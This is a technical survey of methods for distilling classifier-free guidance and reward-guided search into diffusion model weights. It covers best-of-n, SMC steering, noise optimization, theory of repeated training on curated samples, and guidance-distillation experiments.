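# Distilling inference-time search and guidance into diffusion model weights

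## Guidance, search and what it means to move them into the weights

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by gradually removing noise. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX start with a field of random numbers and turn it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. Some starting fields lead to much better pictures than others, so people use guidance or search to improve the results. Guidance pushes every step harder towards the prompt, while search generates many candidates and keeps the one that a second network, called a reward model, scores highest. Neither method changes the generator, and both require extra computation for every image.

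Distillation means training one model to reproduce the output of a procedure that takes more compute. To distill guidance or search, developers run the steering during training and adjust a network's weights until its ordinary samples look like steered ones. Replacing a repeated computation with a network that predicts its result is also called amortization.

### From noise to image

Training starts with a real image $x_0$ and a noise field $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. For some time $t$ between 0 (clean) and $T$ (pure noise), the training program mixes the two:

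$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ falls and $\sigma_t$ rises as $t$ grows. The network receives the mixture, the time and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error. Flow-matching models such as FLUX use the same formula for the mixture (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024, *ReNO*), but they usually predict a direction of travel between noise and image instead of the noise itself.

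A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image, because one can solve the equation for $x_0$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

Early in sampling, this estimate is blurry because it is roughly the average of all the images that $x_t$ could still become. The sampler therefore works in small steps. At each step, it mixes $\hat{x}_0$ with slightly less noise than before and runs the network again on the result. A deterministic sampler reuses the predicted noise in each mix, so the starting noise alone determines the final image. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise during sampling, so the same starting noise can lead to many images.

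Each step needs at least one full pass through a very large network, and these passes take up most of the time. Researchers therefore measure compute by counting network evaluations, or NFEs (number of function evaluations). In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use 30 NFEs for an ordinary image from FLUX.1-dev, because quality soon levels off with more steps. NFEs are a fair measure only between models of the same size, so they switch to estimated floating-point operations when comparing FLUX.1-dev with the smaller PixArt-Σ.

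### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got one network to do two jobs. During training they deleted the class label (their counterpart of a prompt) from a random share of the examples, so the network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. Deleting 10 or 20 percent of the labels worked about equally well, and 50 percent worked worse. At each sampling step they ran the network both ways and extrapolated:

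$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The guidance scale is $w$, and $w = 0$ gives the ordinary conditional model. Many papers use $\gamma = 1 + w$ instead, so $\gamma = 1$ means no guidance. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (Ramanan and Rajagopalan, 2026) follows this convention. A "guidance scale of 3" can therefore mean $w = 3$ or $w = 2$, depending on the paper.

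The formula uses two network outputs where unguided sampling needs one, which doubles the computation per step. Classifier guidance, the older method, steers samples with a separate and usually smaller classifier. To match its speed, Ho and Salimans would have had to cut their sampler from 256 steps to 128. At 128 steps their best FID (an error measure explained below; lower is better) was 3.02 instead of 2.43, slightly worse than the classifier-guided model's 2.97.

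Guidance also costs variety. Read as a statement about probabilities, the formula corresponds at each noise level to sampling from

$$\tilde p_t(x_t \mid c) \propto p_t(x_t \mid c)\left(\frac{p_t(x_t \mid c)}{p_t(x_t)}\right)^{w}$$

The ratio in brackets is large for images that are far more likely with the prompt than without it. Raising it to a power shifts probability towards images that clearly match the prompt. For the prompt "a dog", a retriever facing the camera becomes more likely relative to a dog half hidden behind a sofa. This interpretation is an idealization because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any probability.

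Their measurements on 128-pixel ImageNet images show the trade-off. The Inception Score, which rises when a classifier recognizes the images with confidence, went from 82 without guidance to 158 at $w = 0.3$ and 421 at $w = 4$. FID improved from 7.27 to 2.43 at $w = 0.3$, then worsened to 21.53 at $w = 4$. Increasing guidance beyond $w = 0.3$ made the images more recognizable but less varied, and strongly guided samples also had saturated colours.

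### Three kinds of live search

Guidance changes every sample in the same way, while live search uses computation to find a particular sample that scores well. Ma and colleagues divide any search over noises into a verifier and an algorithm. The verifier is a function that takes an image, and perhaps its prompt, and returns a number. The algorithm uses those numbers to propose and choose noises. A reward model is one kind of verifier.

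**Best-of-n** is the simplest algorithm. It draws $n$ starting noises, runs the sampler to the end on each, scores the $n$ finished images, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes $n$ times as many network evaluations as generating one image, plus $n$ calls to the reward model. One of the search budgets Ma and colleagues used for FLUX.1-dev was 2,880 evaluations, enough for 96 candidates at 30 evaluations per image.

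They also tried two local search algorithms. Zero-order search starts from one noise field, tries a few neighbours at a fixed distance, moves to the best one and repeats. Search over paths partly denoises a few samples, adds fresh noise to make several variants of each, removes slightly more noise than it added, keeps the best variants and repeats. Best-of-n reached higher values of the score being optimised. On ImageNet the two local methods reduced variety less, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the methods staying close to their starting points.

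**Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) steering** starts choosing before the images are finished. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give a general version. With the unmodified base model doing the denoising, it runs as follows:

1. Start $N$ partial samples, or particles, from independent noises, with equal weights.
2. Move each particle one denoising step with a stochastic sampler.
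3. Estimate the final reward each particle is heading for. The usual shortcut is to compute the predicted clean image $\hat{x}_0$ and give that to the reward model.
4. Multiply each particle's weight by $\exp((v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the estimate from step 3 and $\alpha$ is a temperature. A particle whose prospects have improved gains weight.
5. If the weights have become very uneven, draw $N$ particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to weight, and reset the weights. Good particles get copied and bad ones disappear.
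6. Return to step 2 until the images are clean.

For the same number of samples, the generator uses as much compute as in best-of-n, but more of it goes into promising candidates. The reward model also has to run during sampling, on those blurry early images. As $\alpha$ shrinks, one particle takes nearly all the weight, and resampling can fill the final batch with near-copies of a single image. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, treat best-of-n and resampling as two ways of exploring the same tree of partial samples. They point out that copies of a particle stay identical to the end under a deterministic sampler, so there they only prune, which lets them start with more particles for the same compute.

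**Gradient optimization of the starting noise** takes a single noise field and improves it. In ReNO, Eyring and colleagues generate an image, score it with several reward models, compute how the score would change with every number in the noise, and take a step uphill:

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\epsilon\Big[K(\epsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\epsilon, c),\, c\big)\Big]$$

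$G$ is the frozen generator, $R_i$ are the reward models with weights $\lambda_i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\lVert\epsilon\rVert - \lVert\epsilon\rVert^2/2$ keeps the noise vector near its normal length without restricting its direction. It peaks at length $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is very close to the typical length of a random Gaussian vector with $d$ entries. After 50 steps, the program returns the highest-scoring image from the run.

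ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image on one A100 GPU, and it is this fast only because $G$ is a one-step generator. Gradients tend to explode or vanish when they pass back through dozens of denoising steps, and earlier methods of this kind took 10 to 40 minutes per image. ReNO also needs a differentiable reward, whereas best-of-n and SMC steering need only a number, which a hand-written rule can supply.

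### The distribution a search aims at

Uehara and colleagues describe guidance and reward-driven sampling as approximations to one target, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{C}\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\alpha\big)$$

$p_{\text{base}}$ is the unmodified base model's distribution, $r$ is the reward, and $C$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the base model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\alpha = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\alpha = 0.1$. Classifier-free guidance has the same form, with $w$ in place of $1/\alpha$. Its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability with the prompt and its probability without it.

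The tilted distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions $p$, it maximizes the average reward minus $\alpha$ times $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when $p$ produces samples that $q$ never would. In the optimization problem, it penalizes moving away from the base model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

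The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments affects what a distilled student learns. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$ heavily penalizes the student for missing anything the teacher produces, so the student spreads out to cover everything. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$ penalizes it for producing what the teacher would not, and it can settle on part of the teacher's range with little penalty. Uehara and colleagues describe this second objective as more mode-seeking. Two students of the same teacher can therefore differ in variety because of the loss function alone.

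### Reward models and yardsticks

Several reward models recur throughout this literature. Eyring and colleagues use four of them together.

- ImageReward builds on BLIP, a network for images and text, and learned from people's ratings and rankings of generated images.
- PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) also learned from human preferences. Both start from a large version of CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a common space.
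- CLIPScore uses CLIP directly and measures how close the image lies to its prompt. It contains no preference data.

A fifth, the LAION aesthetic predictor, estimates how people would rate the look of an image and takes no prompt at all.

GenEval has about 550 prompts that specify details about objects, such as how many to show or what colour each of two should be. An object detector checks whether the image matches the prompt. It is therefore hard to score well just by making attractive images, though a developer could use the checker as a reward too.

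Optimizing any of these scores risks reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking and saw a mild case on FLUX.1-dev. Choosing images by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. The remedy is to evaluate on a held-out metric, one not used in selection or training. This is a weaker check when the two scores come from related models, as PickScore and HPSv2 do.

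Variety needs separate measures because every reward model listed here scores one image at a time. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures the distance between the two sets using the means and covariances of their features. A high FID can result from poor image quality, low variety or both. Recall measures only coverage, as the share of real images that fall inside the region of feature space occupied by the generated images.

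Both compare a model with a reference collection, and neither shows whether ten images for one prompt look alike. Pairwise diversity scores measure that similarity directly. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 seeds for each prompt and averaged the similarity within the batch, using DINO features (which capture content) and, separately, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. LPIPS is normally a distance, where higher means more varied, but they report it as a similarity, where lower does. Readers therefore need to check the direction in each paper before comparing numbers.

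### Four routes into the weights

Uehara and colleagues' reason for distillation is that steering makes sampling slow. Their general recipe treats the steered sampler as a teacher and fine-tunes the base model to replicate its trajectories, over several rounds if necessary. Image researchers have developed four methods of this kind, which differ in their requirements for the reward.

| Route | Teacher | What is trained | What the reward must supply | Cost of an image afterwards |
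|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance distillation | The CFG prediction, at two evaluations per step | The generator | Nothing; there is no reward | One evaluation per step, half the guided cost |
| Fine-tuning on selected samples | Best-of-n or SMC steering | The generator | A score | Same as the base model |
| Noise refiner | Noise optimization, or the reward directly | A small network that changes the starting noise; the generator stays frozen | Usually a gradient | The generator plus one pass of the small network |
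| Reward in step distillation | A multi-step sampler, usually guided, together with a reward model | A student that needs few steps | Usually a gradient | One to about eight evaluations |

Whether distillation is worth doing depends on how much of the gain the student keeps. A convenient measure is the retained gain, which is the student's improvement over the base model divided by the improvement from live search. If the base model scores 0.50, live search 0.70 and the student 0.60, the student has retained half the gain. The fraction depends on the amount of search, since a student that matches best-of-4 may fall well short of best-of-100, and it is not very informative when search barely improves on the base model.

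Distillation probably loses some of the benefit of search, because a live search evaluates candidates for the prompt at hand, while a student has to generalize from the prompts in its training set. Uehara and colleagues add that turning reward feedback into training data can lose information that a live search would use directly. Ma and colleagues found that search still improved results after fine-tuning. Diffusion-DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images, raised the PickScore of SDXL from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding search raised it to 23.54. PickScore was part of the verifier that chose the images, so the second gain somewhat overstates the benefit of search.

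The other question is whether distillation compounds reward hacking and the loss of diversity. Live search limits both. Best-of-n can make an image at most $n$ times as likely as it was before, because the image still has to appear among $n$ draws from the original model. Ma and colleagues argue that search leaves the learned model unchanged and so returns images from within its distribution, whereas heavy fine-tuning on an aesthetic or CLIP reward can collapse a model onto a single high-scoring kind of image. Eyring and colleagues make a similar case for ReNO, which freezes the generator and regularizes the noise. Yet they stop after 50 steps to avoid images that exploit the reward models, so these constraints don't fully prevent reward hacking. Three of the four routes in the table change the generator, and repeated rounds of selection and training can push it past the $n$-fold limit that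 holds for a single search.

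## What theory predicts when a model is trained on selected samples

When developers train a model on selected images and then search again, the $n$-fold limits of the separate searches multiply. This is easiest to see with a perfect student, whose samples follow exactly the distribution of its training images. Real students fall short of this, but the perfect case shows where repeated training leads and how fast.

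### Repeated best-of-n

Fix a prompt, and let $F(r)$ be the share of base-model images whose reward is at most $r$. The best of $n$ independent images scores at most $r$ only when all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(r)^n$. A perfect student of best-of-n therefore has the reward distribution $F^n$. Best-of-n applied to that student gives $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$, and $k$ rounds of search and training give

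$$F_k = F^{\,n^k}$$

Three rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-64, but each training image takes only 4 candidates per round, or 12 over three rounds, instead of 64. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to train language models. It distills best-of-2 into the model, then repeats the process starting from the improved model.

Write $N = n^k$ and suppose that no two images tie. The student's distribution and its distance from the base model $p_0$ are then

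$$p_N(x) = N\,F(r(x))^{N-1}\,p_0(x), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p_0) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The second formula is the average of $\log(p_N/p_0)$ over the student's images, for which $\log F$ averages $-1/N$. With $n = 4$ it gives these values, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms):

| Rounds | Equivalent search | KL from the base model | Where the student's median image ranks among base-model images | Share of images from the base model's lower half |
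|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 84th percentile | 6% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 96th percentile | 0.002% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 99th percentile | Practically none |

These numbers are the same for every reward and every base model, so we can't tell from them whether the lost half was blurry pictures or all the dogs seen from the side.

After repeated rounds, the retained gain also depends on which best-of-n it is measured against. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The base model averages 0.50, best-of-4 averages 0.80, and a perfect student after three rounds of best-of-4 training averages 0.985. This student has retained 162 percent of the gain from live best-of-4, or 100 percent of the gain from best-of-64.

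A pass-or-fail reward limits how far repeated training can drift, because all passing images tie. A finely graded reward sets no such limit. For example, if a base model passes 20 percent of the time, best-of-4 passes 59 percent of the time, and three perfect rounds bring the rate to practically 100 percent. Further selection then has practically no effect. The KL can never exceed $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, and the passing images keep their original proportions.

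Developers can also train a model that will still be used with search. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that hold best-of-n fixed at sampling time and train the model to supply good candidates for it. Such a model learns to mix its best outputs with more varied ones, because best-of-n gains little from near-identical candidates. Distilling a model to work without search does not reward this variety.

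### Repeated exponential weights

Instead of keeping only the winner, a developer can weight every sample by $\exp(r/\alpha)$. A perfect student then learns the reward-tilted distribution at temperature $\alpha$. Each further round multiplies in the same factor, so after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x)/\alpha\big)$$

Three rounds at a temperature of 1 have the same effect as one round at a temperature of 1/3. Consider a base model that produces three types of image with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\alpha = 1$:

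| Rounds | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 0.61 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads over the types, and its maximum here is 1.10. It rises at first because the rare type becomes more common, but by the third round it is lower than at the start. A developer who checked diversity only after the first round would conclude that selection had improved it.

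Exponential weights depend on the size of reward differences, while best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. If the rarest type had a reward of 1.001 instead of 2, three rounds of exponential weighting would raise its share to 15 percent instead of 78. Three rounds of best-of-4 would raise it to 96 percent with either reward. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on order makes best-of-n harder to hack. It does prevent a single extremely high score from dominating, but over repeated rounds even a type with a negligible lead in reward takes nearly the entire share.

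### Where retraining on curated images ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the long-run result. Their motivating case was Midjourney, an image service whose users pick one of four pictures, some of which end up in public training sets. In their model, the generator makes $K$ images in each round and a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The next generator learns from the picks by maximum likelihood:

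$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = K\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + S}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over the other $K-1$ images. The right-hand side stays below $K$, the same cap as in best-of-n. As $K$ grows, it approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{r}$, so the update becomes exponential weighting with $\alpha = 1$. In that limit, $t$ rounds are equivalent to maximizing the reward with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$ relative to the original model, so the penalty weakens with every round.

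The theorem assumes a perfect student and a reward that stays the same throughout. It also requires a highest reward $r_*$ that the base model can at least come arbitrarily close to. Under these conditions, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average reward stops rising only when every image has the same reward, so it converges to the maximum, $r_*$, and the variance of the reward converges to zero. If the base model produces images with reward exactly $r_*$ with positive probability, the student converges to the base model restricted to those images.

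This collapse is less severe when more images tie for the highest reward. All the tied images remain in their original proportions, so training with a pass-or-fail checker could preserve plenty of variety. Scores from a learned reward model such as ImageReward almost never tie, so the set of top-scoring images may be tiny or have zero probability. If it has zero probability, the theorem guarantees only that the reward approaches its maximum.

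Adding reference data prevents this. Ferbach and colleagues take a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of each training set from real images or from the original model, and the rest from curated images. No type of image can then fall below $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference frequency, because the reference data puts it back every round. The average of $e^{r}$ still ends up higher than in the reference data, provided rewards differ. Drift also has an upper limit:

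$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big) \quad \text{if } \lambda < \frac{1}{K-1}$$

The condition means that curated images make up less than $1/K$ of the training set. With $K = 4$ and one curated image in seven, the limit is 0.69 nats. In the three-type example, drawing half of each training set from the base model makes the shares settle at about 0.40, 0.19 and 0.41. Without it, the highest-reward type takes over completely. (Reward-weighted flow matching can use a different safeguard, a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move.)

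Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They rewarded images for a classifier's confidence that the images showed an airplane, and over ten rounds the model collapsed to airplanes. Rewarding the classifier's confidence in any class, rather than only in airplanes, also made the class shares increasingly uneven. When they mixed one curated image with every two real ones, the shares stayed roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

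### Conflicting and drifting rewards

Developers often use several reward models at once. Adding up the scores creates one new reward, so the model still heads for the images with the highest total. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied what happens when each selection uses one reward chosen at random, $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise. With many candidates, the update is

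$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = \frac{q}{Z_1}\,e^{r_1(x)} + \frac{1-q}{Z_2}\,e^{r_2(x)}$$

where $Z_i$ is the current average of $e^{r_i}$. The averages make the process self-correcting. Suppose the images that score well on $r_1$ become rare. $Z_1$ then falls, and each of them gets a larger boost whenever $r_1$ does the choosing. If the two groups of high-scoring images are far enough apart, the $r_1$ group's share returns to $q$.

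The proof assumes that the base model can produce both groups, that the groups don't overlap, and that the share of all other images falls in every round. Each reward still assigns some value to the other's favoured images. Falahati and colleagues bound this leakage with factors $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, which shrink exponentially as the rewards separate. The long-run share of the $r_1$ group then lies between $(q-\kappa_1)/(1-\kappa_1)$ and $q/(1-\kappa_2)$. With $q = 0.5$ and both factors at 0.1, that is between 0.44 and 0.56. When leakage vanishes, the final mixture is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with $q$ and $1-q$ as exponents.

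Their CIFAR-10 experiment supports the theory for balanced rewards. Class entropy, which is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common, ended at 1.10 for two equally weighted rewards and at 0.03 for a single reward. But at $q = 0.3$ it was only 0.04, while a stable 30–70 mixture of two classes would give 0.61. The bound allows total collapse only when leakage is at least $q$. Either the rewards leaked that much, or something outside the theory, such as small samples or imperfect training, eliminated the minority class.

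Preferences can also change in response to the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' taste shift slightly in each round towards the average image they see. Without reference data, the process can converge on any single image, which is then all the model generates and all users want. It converges on a particular image if that image starts with a large enough advantage. In their CIFAR-10 runs, an initial preference for airplanes raised the airplane share from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led the model to generate mostly cats. With 90 percent real data, the classes stayed close to evenly represented in both runs.

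With enough reference data, training provably reaches the same end point regardless of where it starts, but the sufficient condition is far too strict to guide practice. The condition depends on how sharply users distinguish between images. At a sharpness of 1, curated images would have to make up less than 0.3 percent of the training set. At the sharpness of 5 used in the experiments, the limit is below one in ten billion, yet a share of 10 percent worked. A frozen reward model doesn't drift this way, so the result is relevant to developers who keep updating their reward model on ratings of their generator's latest images.

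### How imperfect students miss the target

Most students cannot match the selected distribution exactly, and the loss function determines what kind of errors they make. Fine-tuning a diffusion model on selected images with the denoising loss approximately maximizes their likelihood. Maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$. Distribution matching, which is common in step distillation, usually minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, on samples that the student generates.

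A one-dimensional example shows the difference between forward and reverse KL. Let the teacher's samples form two equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and let the student be a single bell curve. The best student under forward KL has mean 0 and variance 10. It covers both clusters, but 25 percent of its samples land between −1 and 1, where the teacher puts only 2 percent. In an image model, samples in that gap would be poor or blended pictures. The best student under reverse KL sits almost exactly on one cluster, so nearly all its samples look right, but it misses the other cluster.

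Sessa and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL as losses for a language model that summarizes news articles, using best-of-8 as the teacher. Forward KL alone reached a lower reward than reverse KL. An equal mixture of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence, reached a reward similar to reverse KL's while keeping both divergences low. Forward KL was simpler to estimate because it needs only the selected samples, while reverse KL requires an estimate of how each of the student's own samples ranks among the base model's.

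Later rounds of selection can remove bad images that a student produces, but they cannot restore a type of image that the student no longer makes, because selection only reweights the images the student generates. Repeated training with reverse KL therefore needs a continuing supply of reference data more than forward KL does.

### What a guided sampler actually samples

Guidance distillation has a different problem because the teacher's target is unclear. Even when the network's predictions are perfect, the finished images generally don't follow the tilted distribution $p_0(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p_0(x)^{1-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 1 + w$, although the CFG formula gives the score (the direction in which log-probability rises fastest) of a tilted distribution at each noise level.

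An ordinary diffusion sampler works because the distribution at each noise level is a noisier version of the one before. CFG adds noise to the prompted and unprompted distributions and then tilts the results, which is not equivalent to tilting the clean distributions and then adding noise. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) explains that the tilted distributions at separate noise levels need not form a path that samples can follow.

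Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, give an example that they can solve exactly. Without a prompt, the data follow a bell curve of variance 2, and with the prompt the variance is 1. Their formulas give the following variances for guided samples:

| $\gamma$ | Tilted distribution | CFG with a stochastic sampler | CFG with a deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
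| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

Guidance makes the two samplers' otherwise identical distributions differ, and both have less variety than the tilted distribution. In a second example, the prompt selects one of two well-separated clusters. Tilting the clean distribution would barely change that cluster, but CFG shifts it, and the deterministic sampler also makes it lopsided. The clusters overlap at high noise levels, so the tilt has an effect there that later steps don't fully undo.

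*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves a more limited benefit that holds for general data. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ belongs to the prompted class $c$. With a stochastic sampler and exact scores, CFG lowers the average of $1/p(c \mid x)$. An image with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 in that average, and one with 0.99 counts as about 1, so the average mostly reflects how often clear failures occur. The result doesn't specify which distribution the successful images follow.

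A student trained on guided samples therefore copies one particular sampler at one guidance scale. In the bell-curve example, a perfect student of the deterministic sampler at $\gamma = 7.5$ would have about one-twentieth of the tilted distribution's variance, entirely because the teacher's samples are already that narrow. To measure what distillation itself loses, researchers need to compare the student with live guided samples from the same sampler.

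### Imperfect rewards, finite samples and new prompts

The convergence theorems apply to the reward used for selection, which may differ from the quality people want. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let a fraction of selections follow a second reward instead of the true one. The true reward still rises when the two are positively correlated among the model's current images. If the correlation is negative, the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, even when real data is added.

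The correlation can change sign during training. In the three-type example, suppose the true qualities are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the reward model overrates the rarest type. Average quality rises from 0.28 to 0.49 and then 0.61 in the first two rounds, but drops to 0.58 in the third and approaches 0.50 with further rounds, even though the reward score rises throughout.

Finite samples speed up the loss of rare images. After five rounds in the same example, the lowest-reward type should still make up 0.06 percent of images. A training set of 1,000 selected images would contain none of that type about half the time, and a student trained only on a set with none would get no training signal to keep producing it.

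The formulas for $F^{n^k}$ apply to one prompt at a time, but a student shares its weights across all prompts. The identity doesn't cover prompts that the developer never searched. On those, the student might carry over sharper textures, which suit almost any picture, without having learned to draw the right number of objects. Keeping the highest-scoring images from one pool shared by all prompts also skews the training set toward easy prompts, leaving the fewest examples for the prompts where the base model most needs help.

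## Experiments that distill classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance is the easiest kind of steering to distill because the teacher is a fixed formula. For any noisy image, prompt and guidance scale, the formula combines two passes of the network into the exact prediction the student should make. Training doesn't require generating finished images, scoring them and discarding most of them, and there is no external reward model for the student to exploit. The student also starts with most of the ability it needs, because a single network makes both the prompted and unprompted predictions. Ho and Salimans got the unprompted prediction by giving the network a null token in place of the class label.

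### First the guidance, then the steps

In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) distilled guided models in two stages. The first stage removes the second network evaluation from every step, and the next stage reduces the number of steps. They applied the guidance formula to the predicted clean image instead of the predicted noise, which is equivalent.

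The student $\hat{x}_\eta$ takes the guidance scale $w$ as an extra input. Its loss is the squared distance to the teacher's guided prediction $\hat{x}^w_\theta$, with a weight $a_t$ that depends on the noise level:

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{w,t,x_0,\epsilon}\Big[a_t\,\big\lVert \hat{x}_\eta(x_t, c, w) - \hat{x}^w_\theta(x_t, c)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

One update goes as follows:

1. Take a real image and its prompt, pick a random time $t$, and add noise to get $x_t$.
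2. Draw $w$ at random from a chosen range, such as 0 to 4.
3. Run the frozen teacher with and without the prompt, and combine the two predictions at scale $w$.
4. Run the student once, with $w$ as an input, and adjust its weights to bring its prediction closer to the combined one.

The student begins as a copy of the teacher, with the guidance scale $w$ as a new input. The network receives $w$ as a set of sines and cosines, much as it already receives the time. After training, the user can choose any scale in the range and get the guided prediction from one evaluation.

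The second stage is progressive distillation, an existing method for unguided models. It uses DDIM, a deterministic sampler. The teacher takes two DDIM steps, from time $t$ through $t'$ to $t''$, and the student learns to cover the same distance in one. A DDIM step is linear in the predicted image, so one can solve for the single prediction that would land in the right place:

$$\tilde{x}^w = \frac{x_{t''} - (\sigma_{t''}/\sigma_t)\,x_t}{\alpha_{t''} - (\sigma_{t''}/\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}, \qquad L_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[a_t\,\big\lVert \hat{x}_{\eta_2}(x_t, c, w) - \tilde{x}^w\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

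The trained student then becomes the teacher for the next round, which uses half as many steps. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, Meng and colleagues took ten rounds to go from 1,024 steps to one. They used 50,000 updates for each of the first eight rounds and 100,000 for each of the last two, for a total of 600,000.

This makes the second stage compute-intensive. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models*, estimate that progressive distillation takes more than 100 hours to produce a two-step model, even for CIFAR-10's tiny images. They attribute much of that time to training at thousands of timesteps when the finished sampler uses only a few. Their method trains only at the timesteps the sampler will use, and it lets the student continue from its own intermediate images so that it learns to correct earlier errors. It reached a comparable FID after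 about 8 minutes on one A100 GPU.

Meng and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage. They trained a student to make the prompted and unprompted predictions separately, each over progressively longer steps, and applied guidance afterwards. This performed badly on CIFAR-10 with $w = 0$, where the FID was 42.0 with 16 steps and 20.1 with 256, compared with 2.7 for the original model. The two training targets combine algebraically into the correct guided result, so they did not cause the failure. Nor can it be due only to extrapolation magnifying the errors in the two predictions, since there is no extrapolation at $w = 0$.

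### How closely the students matched

After both stages, the ImageNet students came close to the teacher in a few sampling steps. Each cell gives FID, with the Inception Score in brackets. The student rows use the deterministic sampler.

| Sampler | $w=0$ | $w=0.3$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1 step | 22.74 (26) | 14.85 (37) | 7.54 (75) | 10.71 (119) | 18.72 (157) |
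| Student, 4 steps | 4.14 (47) | 2.17 (70) | 7.95 (129) | 17.61 (178) | 26.45 (207) |
| Student, 8 steps | 2.79 (51) | 2.05 (76) | 9.33 (136) | 18.80 (182) | 26.62 (203) |
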